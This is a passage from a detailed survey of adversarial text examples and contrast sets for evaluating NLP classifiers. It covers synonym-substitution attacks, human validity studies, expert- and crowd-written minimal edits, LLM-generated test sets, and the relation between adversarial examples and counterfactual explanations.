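- The allowed edits determine which texts the program can reach. It might replace any word with one from a list of related words, such as "riveting", "absorbing" and "clutching" for "gripping".
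- The constraints reject bad candidates. "Clutching" is a synonym of "gripping" when a hand does it, but not when a film does, so a good constraint would remove it.
- The search decides which words to change and in what order. It stops when a text meets the constraints and reaches the goal, as Edit B ("The movie was riveting from start to finish") did.

Attackers report a success rate, the share of correctly labelled texts for which the search reaches the goal. A better search raises this rate, but so do looser constraints, and a new program often differs from its predecessor in both. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, reported a higher success rate for their program TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for theirs. Morris and colleagues then ran both searches on film-review sentences under identical constraints and found that TextFooler's advantage had come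 from its looser constraints. Alzantot's search succeeded more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% under TextFooler's constraints and by 12.0% to 10.6% under much stricter ones, though it queried the classifier more than 40 times as often.

### From misspellings to added sentences

Some of the earliest attacks changed single characters. *HotFlip* (2017) gives examples in which changing one character makes a character-level classifier misclassify a text. Readers mentally correct most misspellings, so the gold label usually still applies. But a spelling checker can correct them too, which makes these attacks easy to defend against.

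Synonym substitution leaves the spelling intact. Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of edited versions and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. They tested it against a neural network that labelled 90% of IMDB film reviews correctly. The algorithm changed the prediction for 97% of the reviews they tried, replacing 14.7% of the words on average. One review complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot". Replacing "terrible" with "horrific" and making a few other changes moved the prediction from negative, at 78.0% confidence, to positive, at 59.8%. No reader would take the new version for praise, so the new prediction is wrong. TextFooler ranks words by how much the prediction changes when it deletes them, then replaces the top-ranked words with close neighbours in an embedding space. It reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6% while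 changing 6.1% of the words.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models*, collected rewordings that kept the meaning but changed the prediction, and turned them into replacement rules that apply to many texts. Such a rule is more useful to a developer than a single failure. Ribeiro and colleagues report that the rules caused four times as many mistakes as the bugs that human experts found, and that retraining on additional data removed many of the bugs without lowering accuracy.

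An adversarial text can also keep its gold label without being a paraphrase. Jia and Liang's distractor sentences add information to a passage, which changes its meaning but not the correct answer. They lowered the average score of sixteen published systems from 75% to 36%. When the added words didn't have to be grammatical, the average for four systems fell to 7%.

### What readers thought of the edits

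Alzantot and colleagues checked their results by asking 20 volunteers to label 100 adversarial reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. The volunteers also rated how much each edited review differed from its original, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Alzantot and colleagues call the average rating of 2.23 a small difference, although it is only slightly below the scale's midpoint of 2.5.

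Morris and colleagues ran a larger study of this older program and TextFooler. They took 100 successful edits for each combination of program and dataset, and ten crowd workers judged each edit. The workers saw the original and edited texts side by side with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes "preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the older program's averaged 2.70.

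Morris and colleagues avoided asking whether the texts were "similar", because people tend to call two passages similar if they share most of their words, even when they mean different things.

LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's edits and 32% of the older program's. Judges shown a mix of real film-review sentences and TextFooler's versions told them apart 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

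### What stricter constraints did to the success rate

Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which uses TextFooler's search with stricter constraints. They asked crowd workers whether edits kept the meaning, and set the similarity thresholds at the scores where workers agreed, on average, that they did. The embeddings of the old and new word must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 (1 means they point in the same direction), up from 0.5 in TextFooler. The original and edited sentences must have a similarity of at least 0.98, and LanguageTool must find no new errors.

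The table gives the results against BERT. Yelp contains reviews of businesses, MR contains single sentences from film reviews, and MNLI contains sentence pairs like those in SNLI. Crowd workers rated meaning only for the three sets of reviews.

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
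| Meaning kept (1–5), TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Meaning kept (1–5), TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |

The threshold on word similarity accounted for most of the drop. Without it, the success rate rose back to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check raised it by less than two points. *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar effect with other programs. On AG News, a word-similarity threshold of only 0.5 cut the success rate of PWWS, which takes its replacements from WordNet, from 65% to 16%. It cut the success rate of BERT-Attack, which generates replacements with a language model, from 79% to 21%.

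Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to current synonym attacks that actually preserve meaning and grammar. I would narrow this slightly if the claim is about BERT in general, because a high threshold removes good replacements as well as bad ones.

 

Hauser and colleagues object that Morris's thresholds discard many substitutions that their own raters accepted. The TFAdjusted figures therefore measure how often one cautious search succeeds, and an attacker with a better test of meaning might succeed more often. The figures also exclude attacks that rephrase whole sentences. Some of the edits that pass the thresholds do expose clear errors. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" flipped BERT's prediction.

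### When a successful attack is a correct prediction

Many of the edits that the stricter constraints removed had changed the meaning of the text. In a review praising a cast's portrayals, TextFooler replaced "beautifully articulated" with "terribly jointed". It changed a story "powerful enough" to leave the screen sizzling into one "pompous enough" to do so, and a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Each time, BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, and TextFooler counted the edit as a success.

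A reader could well agree with BERT's new label. If so, the edit failed to preserve the meaning as required, the gold label changed along with the prediction, and BERT made no error. The edit is then like Edit A, where "boring" replaced "gripping" and the model labelled the new text correctly.

The usual scores can't detect this, because they compare the new prediction with the old label. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, measures robustness as the drop in accuracy between original and adversarial texts:

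Δ = (1/N) Σ ( 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ] − 1[f(xᵢ′) = yᵢ] )

Each bracket counts 1 if the prediction matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The second bracket still uses the original text's label, yᵢ. If an edit has changed the gold label, a model that predicts the new label is marked wrong, while an over-stable model that still predicts the old one is marked right. The adversarial texts in this study come from AdvGLUE++, a collection built partly with TextFooler, so the problem also affects tests of large language models.

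Wrong labels may also harm training. When Morris and colleagues added 7,382 of TextFooler's edits to a training set of 9,595 film-review sentences, BERT's test accuracy fell slightly. It rose slightly when they added 825 edits from TFAdjusted instead. Mislabelled texts could explain the difference, but the two sets of edits also differed greatly in size.

### How many adversarial texts are invalid?

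Published estimates of the share of adversarial texts that are invalid include 28%, around 90%, and 96% to 99%. They vary widely, mainly because they measure different things.

The lowest figure comes from Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They asked 378 people for the sentiment of reviews of up to 50 words, some original and some edited by one of nine word-substitution programs. This is the most direct test of the gold label, because the participants did the classifier's task. Their answers matched the original label for 71.86% of the adversarial texts and 88.78% of the unedited ones, so the edits account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement on the adversarial texts.

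The programs also differ widely, which the average does not show. The last column of the table gives a separate rating of how well the edit kept the meaning, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

| Program | Readers' label matches the original | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
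| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.7 |

For the top four programs, readers' agreement with the original label was not significantly lower than for unedited texts. TextFooler's edits thus usually kept the sentiment, even though readers thought they had changed the meaning. For BAE and CLARE, readers agreed with the original label little more often than expected by chance. Both programs, like BERT-Attack, use a language model to find words that fit a gap, and in "The film was ___", "boring" fits as well as "gripping".

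Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed and whether readers still chose the original label. Limiting the number of edits therefore does little to ensure that the gold label still applies.

The highest estimate, 96% to 99%, comes from Hauser and colleagues, and it concerns meaning. Crowd workers rated single word substitutions on a seven-point scale, and a substitution passed if its average was at least 5, "somewhat agree" that it keeps the meaning. For a whole text to count as valid, every substitution in it had to pass. If a share q of substitutions passes and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, the share of valid attacks is approximately:

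Σ p(i) · qⁱ

Even for TextFooler, which did best, q was 0.24 when raters saw the surrounding words. An attack that changes two words would then be valid about 6% of the time, and one that changes three about 1% of the time. The formula wrongly treats the substitutions as independent, but Hauser and colleagues argue that this overstates how often the attacks are valid. The standard is also far stricter than requiring the gold label to stay the same, since a long review can contain several poor synonyms and still be a complaint.

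The figure of around 90% comes from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark (AdvGLUE) covering five language tasks. They state in the abstract that around 90% of the generated examples change the meaning or mislead human annotators, but their account of the filtering doesn't support this. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples because the edits didn't fool the other models or changed too many words. Neither fault shows that the gold label changed. Five people then labelled each remaining example. Another 30% to 40% were removed because fewer than four of the five agreed, and 20% to 30% because the majority chose a different label from the original.

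The examples left after this filtering were still hard for the models of the time. BERT's average score was 85.76 on the ordinary versions of the tasks and 33.68 on AdvGLUE. DeBERTa, the best model tested, fell from 92.67 to 60.86. So a number of adversarial texts do have a stable gold label. These scores don't estimate how often models err on ordinary rewordings, though, because Wang, Xu and colleagues kept a machine-generated edit only if it had already fooled several models.

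### Why automatic checks miss bad edits

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the replacement words. WordNet lists separate synonyms for each sense of a word, but PWWS pools them. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" expresses a good opinion, so "commend" would be a suitable replacement, but PWWS can also substitute "urge", which belongs to the sense of pushing for something. Of 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in AG News items, 20.2% received a synonym in the right sense and 75.4% a synonym in a wrong one. A program identified each word's sense, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the imbalance is large.

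Language models produced even fewer true synonyms. BERT's 30 best candidates for a masked word included an average of 0.08 WordNet synonyms in the right sense. Substituting a word that WordNet doesn't list as a synonym can still leave the gold label unchanged, especially in news items, which are labeled only by topic.

The constraints often can't catch candidates that change the text's meaning. Chiang and Lee replaced words with synonyms, antonyms and random words, and compared the sentence embeddings before and after. Antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as synonyms did. Even random common words mostly left the score above 0.80, and attack programs often use a threshold of around 0.85 or lower. Two sentences that share most of their words get similar embeddings, even when the remaining words reverse the opinion.

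The grammar check also misses errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into a wrong form, LanguageTool detected an average of 0.97 errors. They also noticed that many of the edits made by TFAdjusted, which relied on LanguageTool, were ungrammatical changes of verb form. Such changes easily pass a strict similarity test because forms such as "recommend" and "recommends" have very similar embeddings.

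### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can follow an instruction such as "Is this review positive or negative?" to classify a text without training on the task. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) applies the usual definition of an adversarial example to such classifiers. In one example from *Confidence Elicitation* (2025), replacing two words in a film-review sentence changed Llama-3-8B-Instruct's label from positive to negative.

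*perturber* (2026), which describes a program for making meaning-preserving edits, shows that even a typo or a doubled space can change language models' answers. It gives only a few chosen examples, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. It also used a language model to judge whether each pair of texts meant the same, and *Truth or Twist?* showed that model judges can be a poor guide to whether a label has changed.

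*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found models more stable under rewording, though it tested decisions rather than text classification. A language model rewrote 285 prompts, and two other models compared each rewrite with its original and rejected 23. The researchers read 50 of the rewrites and found no changes in meaning. On the 262 accepted rewrites, none of the four models tested showed a statistically reliable shift in its decisions.

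The two results are compatible. The rewrites in the second study came from a model that had no information about how the tested models would respond, whereas an adversarial search keeps trying changes until one makes the tested model fail. A model can give nearly the same answers to ordinary rewordings on average and still fail on particular ones that a search would find.

Newer adversarial texts do better in human checks than results from the older synonym programs would suggest. In *PromptRobust* (2023), five evaluators compared 100 edited prompts with their originals and found at least 85% acceptable. In *EST-PRM* (2026), three annotators examined 500 edited chains of mathematical reasoning. When the edits padded a chain with extra steps, the final answer stayed the same in 99.2% of cases. This figure is probably high partly because mathematical answers are easier to compare than opinions.

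*LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) used human judgements to decide which kinds of edit to keep. An annotator compared 690 rewritten claims, 30 for each of 23 rhetorical techniques, with the evidence for or against them. The study dropped every technique that kept the gold label in 80% of cases or fewer. The fifteen remaining techniques kept it in 90.22% of cases. Most of the rewrites that lost the label were so vague or so different from the original claim that the evidence no longer showed whether they were true or false, which left no correct label to test the model against.

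## How is a contrast set built, and what does it measure?

To build a contrast set, a person who knows the task edits a test item and decides the correct label of the new text before anyone runs a classifier on it. This avoids a problem with attack programs, which can only estimate whether their edits preserved the gold label.

### Gaps in the test data

Gardner and colleagues designed contrast sets to address what they call systematic gaps, kinds of text that a dataset lacks because of how people collected it. DROP, a collection of questions that require counting or arithmetic on a passage, has several. The most frequent answer to its "How many" questions is 2. Its questions about the order of events usually follow the order in which the passage mentions the events, so a model can often answer without working out any dates.

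The test items share these gaps with the training items, as with the word "cat" in SNLI, so an ordinary test score doesn't reveal such a rule. Collecting more questions in the same way would reproduce the gaps, and language varies too much for anyone to fill them all. Gardner and colleagues therefore fill them only around individual test items, called pivots.

A contrast set C(x) is any sample of texts x′ close to a pivot x, each with its correct label y′. A model is consistent on the set if

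f(x′) = y′ for every (x′, y′) in C(x)

Contrast consistency is the share of sets on which this holds. The published scores require the model to label the pivot correctly too.

Gardner and colleagues specify in a footnote that the labels y′ follow the true boundary, not the model's. They leave it to experts to judge how to measure closeness and which of the nearby texts to pick, so no formula limits the size of an edit.

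### Writing the edits

The experts first list the phenomena that the dataset is meant to test. They then draw pivots from the test set and edit each one to test something on the list. For DROP, they added a reasoning step to a question, inverted its meaning ("shortest" became "longest") or changed the order of two events. In the film reviews, they reversed the opinion and kept the rest coherent. In one review, "extremely tolerant" became "extremely amused" and "quite sick" became "quite happy".

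Another of the ten tasks was parsing, which means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" modifies "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", the phrase "with great urgency" modifies "demanded". The experts changed only the words after the preposition, so a parser has to use the meaning of those words to get both versions right.

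Some edits leave the gold label unchanged. One task is to decide which of two events came first, and in one of its pivots an astronaut "followed a normal progression once she was picked". The contrast set for this pivot includes an edit that moves the "once" clause to the front of the sentence, which keeps the answer the same, and one that replaces "once" with "before", which reverses it.

For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits took between 17 and 50 hours. Parsing edits took 10 to 15 minutes each, because few sentences allow such an edit and the annotator had to redo part of the grammatical analysis.

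Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who create a dataset also write the edits and publish them with it. Anyone who writes the edits later already knows how current models behave, which may influence the choice of edits. Gardner and colleagues wrote their own contrast sets for datasets that were already in use, so those sets don't meet this standard.

### Why the writers don't consult a model

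Suppose someone edited film reviews while watching one classifier's predictions and kept only the edits it got wrong. That classifier would score zero on the finished set, even if it rarely failed on such edits in general. A second classifier with different weaknesses might score well without being any better. Because the scores would depend on how the writer chose the edits, they would not measure how closely either classifier follows the true boundary.

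Gardner and colleagues think that even seeing a model's output while writing edits introduces a subtler form of this bias. They do allow trying a model on a handful of edits beforehand to find out which phenomena are worth the effort. The rule also covers only the edits. DROP's questions had already been filtered to remove those an earlier model could answer, so a model did influence which pivots were available.

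Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. The "almost" is needed because some items, like the reordered astronaut sentence, could be both. If a model got that sentence wrong, the sentence would meet the definition of an adversarial example, although nobody had searched for it.

### Results on ten datasets

For each dataset, Gardner and colleagues trained a model that was among the best of its time on the original data, then tested it on the original test items and the edits. They also tested themselves on four of the datasets, using at least 100 pivots with one edit each, and nobody judged their own edits.

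| Dataset and task | Model: original | Model: edited | Consistency | People: original | People: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: opinion of a film review | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM: is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | – | – |
| DROP: counting and arithmetic on a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | – | – |
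| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | – | – |
| MATRES: which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 | – | – |
| Quoref: who or what does a phrase refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| UD English: what does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | – | – |
| ROPES: applying a cause and effect to a new case | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| MC-TACO: plausible times and durations | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | – | – |

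Every model did worse on the edited texts. On the film reviews, people lost 0.4 points and BERT lost 9.6, which suggests that BERT's drop was not just due to harder or badly labelled texts. On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so harder or badly labelled items could explain much of the model's drop there.

Researchers can also use the list of phenomena to see which kinds of edit a model handles badly. In a sample of 100 DROP edits, the model scored 67.5 when the edit added a reasoning step, but 47.3 when it changed the order of events. The lower score is consistent with a weakness in the original questions, which could usually be answered from the order in which events were mentioned.

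### What consistency adds to accuracy

If a model's errors on pivots and edits were independent, its consistency on pairs would be the product of the two accuracies. For the film reviews, the product is 0.938 × 0.842, or about 79%, close to the reported 77.8%. For parsing, it is 0.647 × 0.460, or about 30%, but the reported consistency is 17.3%.

The comparison is valid only if the accuracy on original texts was measured on the pivots, not on a larger test set. This is true for parsing. Gardner and colleagues state in an appendix that the parser's 64.7% is its accuracy on the 150 unaltered sentences, so the percentages can be converted into numbers of sentences. The numbers in brackets are the values expected if errors were independent.

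| | Edited sentence right | Edited sentence wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 26 (45) | 71 (52) |
| Original wrong | 43 (24) | 10 (29) |

The parser got exactly one of the two versions right in 114 of the 150 pairs. Each pair has only two reasonable attachments for "with", such as "demanded" and "talks", and the correct one always differs between the versions, so a parser that picks the same one both times is right exactly once. The 114 pairs suggest that this parser usually did so, although it may sometimes have picked a third word. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it has a fixed preference for attaching "with" to one word or the other and largely ignores what follows. Its average accuracy of 55% was slightly better than tossing a coin for each sentence, but its consistency was well below the 25% that a coin would have given.

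The film-review figures fail the same check. At most 6.2% + 15.8% = 22.0% of pairs can contain an error, which happens if BERT never misclassifies both the original and the edit in a pair, so consistency must be at least 78.0%. The reported 77.8% is just below that, so the three figures can't all be correct for the same 488 pairs. The discrepancy is only about one review and doesn't affect the main result, but it means that the gap of about one point between 77.8% and 79% isn't evidence of how BERT's errors are distributed.

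Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, turn this kind of comparison into a score. Take n pairs and a model with a correct answers among the 2n items. The number of ways to distribute those answers so that exactly c pairs are completely right is

m(c, a) = C(n, c) · C(n − c, a − 2c) · 2^(a − 2c)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c things from n. The first factor chooses the complete pairs, the second chooses the pairs that are half right, and the third settles which half. With two pairs and two correct answers, for example, there are six possible distributions. Two of them put both correct answers in the same pair and four split them up. Relative consistency is the share of all distributions with a consistency no higher than the model's own.

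The parser and the model tested on ROPES have almost the same ordinary consistency, at 17.3% and 17.6%, but the parser's relative consistency is close to 0% while the ROPES model's is 97.8%. The ROPES model was often wrong, but when it answered one example in a pair correctly, it usually answered the other correctly too. MC-TACO has the lowest consistency of the ten datasets, but its model's relative consistency is still 95.2%.

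The calculation treats all items as equally difficult, although the edits were harder than the pivots for every model. It also requires the accuracy on the pivots, which Johnson and Marasović had to assume was similar to the published accuracy on original test items. Their figures for the parser are more reliable than the others because the appendix confirms its accuracy on the pivots.

### What a perfect score leaves open

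Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. If the gold label is right, an error shows that the model's boundary differs from the true one near the pivot. A perfect score doesn't show that the two boundaries match there, because nobody can write and label every nearby text.

Adding more edits of the same pivots can lower a consistency score but never raise it, so each published score is an upper limit on how well the model does around those pivots. For example, the invented classifier from the start failed a contrast set that included Edit C ("should have been gripping"), but it would have been fully consistent if the set had contained only the pivot and Edit A ("boring").

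For the same reason, scores from sets of different sizes are hard to compare. A model that labels each item correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would be consistent on 81% of pairs but only 53% of sets of six. The film-review sets have one edit per pivot, while the BoolQ sets average almost five.

### Edits written by crowd workers

Kaushik and colleagues had already collected similar edits, but mainly to produce training data. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each of 2,500 film reviews to two people. The workers had to reverse the label with minimal changes and keep the text coherent. Kaushik and colleagues read every revision and rejected about 2%, mostly because the opinion had not changed or the text was spam. They then kept one approved revision per review, chosen at random. Sixty reviews had no approved revision,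 which left 2,440 pairs of original and revised reviews.

Two people who revised the same review mostly changed different words. Their edits overlapped by 25.5% on average (the number of positions both changed, divided by the number either changed). For reviews of up to 50 tokens, the overlap was 41.6%. There are evidently many ways to reverse the opinion in a review, and a dataset with one edit per review contains only one of them.

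Workers edited each SNLI sentence pair towards each of the other two labels, once by changing only the first sentence and once by changing only the second. Three other workers then checked each label. Kaushik and colleagues reviewed the disagreements, and about 9% of the data was discarded. The whole project cost $10,778, at 65 cents per revision and 15 cents per check.

The workers also wrote these edits without a classifier, so the edits satisfy the no-model rule. They differ from a contrast set in who wrote them and why. The workers had no list of phenomena to cover, and 1,707 of the 2,440 review pairs were set aside for training. Kaushik and colleagues also reported accuracy separately for the originals and the revisions, and did not count the pairs in which a model classified both texts correctly.

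The remaining 488 test pairs can still be used like a contrast set, and Gardner and colleagues had experts edit the same 488 reviews for comparison. BERT trained on 19,000 original reviews correctly labelled 88.3% of the crowd's revisions, while Gardner and colleagues' BERT model correctly labelled 84.2% of the experts' edits. The two models were about equally accurate on the original reviews (93.2% and 93.8%), so the experts' edits were probably somewhat harder.

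### Current language models on older sets

In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four recent language models from Chinese companies on the crowd workers' review pairs (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*). The models' accuracy, averaged over the two labels, ranged from 91.7% to 94.8%. One of them, DeepSeek Flash, got both reviews right in 87.7% of pairs, almost exactly the 87.9% that its separate accuracies of 95.5% and 92.0% would give if errors were independent.

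Wang and Song conclude that scoring pairs adds little to scoring single texts. That is true here, but partly because the accuracies, 95.5% and 92.0%, are so high. They force the score for pairs to lie between 87.5% and 92.0%, so even a strong tendency for errors to fall in different pairs could hardly have shown up. The parser's accuracies left a range from 11% to 46%, and there scoring pairs added a good deal.

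All four models gave the wrong label to the same 170 texts. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such text. Nearly half of the 170 were negative reviews that a worker had rewritten as positive, and the models' explanations cited leftover criticism or sarcasm. Some of these cases may therefore be unfinished edits with doubtful gold labels rather than model failures.

Models make more errors on tasks that need more reasoning. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on the DROP contrast set. Consistency was 53.5% for o3-mini and 35.5% for Llama, compared with 39.0% for the 2020 model. They also used CondaQA, which asks what follows from a negated statement and pairs each question with a passage and three edited versions of it. People answered correctly for all four passages 81.6%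 of the time, o3-mini 45.9% and Llama 48.5%. Both models are nearly two years old, so these figures don't measure what the best current systems can do.

Language models can behave somewhat like the parser. *Lost with a Map* (2026) tests them on pairs of questions about which value is currently valid in a conversation, and the correct answer differs between the two questions in a pair. Qwen-7B-IT answered 43.4% of the questions correctly but got both questions right in only 2.7% of the pairs. If the two questions were equally hard and errors were independent, it would have got about 19% of the pairs right. A model that often gives the same value for both questions would produce such a gap. The larger Llama-70B-IT got 72.1% of the pairs right.

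### Contrast sets written by language models

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues advised against automating edits that change the gold label, because a program would usually need to be able to do the task already. Language models can now do many of these tasks. In *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, Lin (2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 3,000 edits of SNLI pairs in 90 minutes. The accuracy of the classifier ELECTRA-small fell from 89.0% on the standard test set to 83.2% on the edits.

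Lin checked 10% of the edits by hand and relied on Gemini for the rest. One of the prompts called for a contradiction that "must be obvious and leave no room for ambiguity". Obvious contradictions make the gold label more reliable, but they move the edits away from the true boundary, the region a contrast set is meant to test.

Such a set is model-free only in the sense that Gemini had no access to ELECTRA's predictions, so it could not tailor the edits to that classifier's weaknesses. A language model still chose the edits and largely decided the gold labels. The likely bias also differs from that of an adversarial search, which makes a test harder by keeping the examples a model gets wrong. A model that writes its own test items may instead favour ones that are easy for models.

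Gill and colleagues found signs of this when they had GPT-4-Turbo write new questions and edits for passages from CondaQA and DROP. They kept only the items that one of them judged valid. Sixteen language-technology researchers then compared samples of the generated and human-written edits. For CondaQA, they often preferred the generated edits, apparently because these were simpler and followed the guidelines more closely. The table shows five models' consistency on each version.

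| | CondaQA: people's edits | CondaQA: GPT-4-Turbo's | DROP: people's edits | DROP: GPT-4-Turbo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 39.5 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 47.7 | 34.0 | 60.0 |
| o3-mini | 41.9 | 52.3 | 60.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.2 | 36.4 | 28.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.5 | 38.6 | 22.0 | 44.0 |

On DROP, the generated version was easier for every model. On CondaQA, it was easier for the three OpenAI models and harder for the other two, and Llama fell from first place to last. Each version has only about 44 sets, so a handful of answers could change the order, though the pattern looks like an advantage for models related to the one that wrote the generated version. Gill and colleagues also dropped generated questions on which fewer than two of three people agreed, which may have removed some of the harder ones.

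Other evidence on such an advantage is mixed. *Silencer* (2025) reports that language models tend to get inflated scores on benchmarks they wrote, in both mathematics and language tasks. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing computer code, found no significant advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the tasks. Three models each wrote 684 candidate tasks, and the tested models ranked very similarly whichever of the three had written the tasks.

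Even a language model that only checks what people have written can bias a test. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied pairs of sentences in English and Quebec French, one grammatical and one not. Many native speakers had judged which sentence in each pair was better. Tang and Qu used language models to flag pairs with doubtful labels. Among the pairs whose labels most people supported, ten other language models scored 18.9 points lower on those the main checker flagged than on those it accepted. Deleting every pair it flagged raised the ten models' accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random made no difference.

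Some of this would happen with human checkers too. Pairs that a single human judge rejected were also harder for the models, by 13.7 points, but the gap was larger for every language-model checker that Tang and Qu had planned to test. Deleting the rejected pairs hardly changed the ranking of the ten models. A set checked by a language model may therefore still show which of two models is better, but it overstates how close either is to human judgement.

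## Is an adversarial example a counterfactual explanation under another name?

Unlike the writers of contrast sets, programs that generate counterfactual explanations or adversarial examples usually run the classifier, and they look for a small edit that changes its prediction. Researchers have disagreed since 2017 about whether the two are the same. They have mostly argued about loan applications and images, and some of their arguments lead to different conclusions for text.

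### Where the difference might lie

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to tell people why an algorithm decided against them. A bank might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. Computer scientists already had methods for finding such changes. DeepFool, for example, attacks image classifiers by looking for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name".

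Wachter and colleagues had two reservations about treating adversarial examples as counterfactual explanations. Attack programs tend to make tiny changes to many variables, while a useful explanation changes only a few. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the range of real images, so they may not describe a "possible world", a way things could have been. Wachter and colleagues thought researchers would need a better account of what real images are like before relying on counterfactuals to explain image classifiers. The same worry applies to text, since most strings of words are not sentences anyone would write.

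Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, agree that the two problems are formally the same, but they reject both reservations, that adversarial examples change too many variables and that they are impossible inputs. Other researchers have fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel, which is the fewest variables possible, yet the change explains nothing. Adversarial images also still work after being printed and photographed with a poor camera, so it is odd to call them impossible. Browne and Swift think the difference lies in what the inputs mean. An applicant knows what an income is, so she can learn something from a change in it, but people learn little from how red one pixel would have to be.

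Freiesleben (2020) objects in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that researchers also attack classifiers whose inputs all have a clear meaning. In one of his examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming to own two more pets than she does. The bank is unlikely to check, and nothing about her has changed. This is an attack even though a number of pets is as easy to understand as an income.

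Examples from text support his objection. Browne and Swift class letters with pixels as raw data, which fits attacks that misspell words. But many attack programs for text replace whole words, and readers know what "movie" and "riveting" mean. Edit B in the invented example ("The movie was riveting from start to finish", which the classifier wrongly labels negative) changes only meaningful words and is still adversarial.

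Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, reviewed 39 papers and listed the properties that designers of counterfactual methods want. A good counterfactual changes the label by changing few features, leaves alone features that a person can't change, and resembles the training data. It also respects causal links. For example, a person who gains a degree must also get older. Attackers, by contrast, want changes that nobody notices. Freiesleben quotes Verma and colleagues' statement that "the desiderata are different", and replies that this depends on who is using the method. An applicant may want a counterfactual to deceive the bank, and an attacker may want realistic inputs because they arouse less suspicion.

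For text, counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples have nearly the same goals. The explanation program MiCE and the attack program TextFooler are both designed to change few words and keep the sentences natural, and a reader who compares the original with the edited text can see the changes in either case. The main goal specific to attacks is to keep the correct label the same.

Some surveys treat adversarial examples as a kind of explanation. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* groups them with counterfactuals and semi-factuals as "contrastive explanations", in which someone changes the input and observes how the model reacts. According to the survey, counterfactuals and adversarial examples "only differ in the goal". Madsen and colleagues also count adversarial examples as explanations, because comparing one with a second text shows where the model's prediction changes, but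 they put counterfactuals in a separate category.

### Freiesleben's definitions

Freiesleben wants a distinction that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. He starts with a classifier f, a distance d and an original input x, and builds up his terms in steps:

- An *alternative* to x is any input x′ with a different prediction, f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- A *counterfactual* is an alternative at the smallest possible distance d(x, x′).
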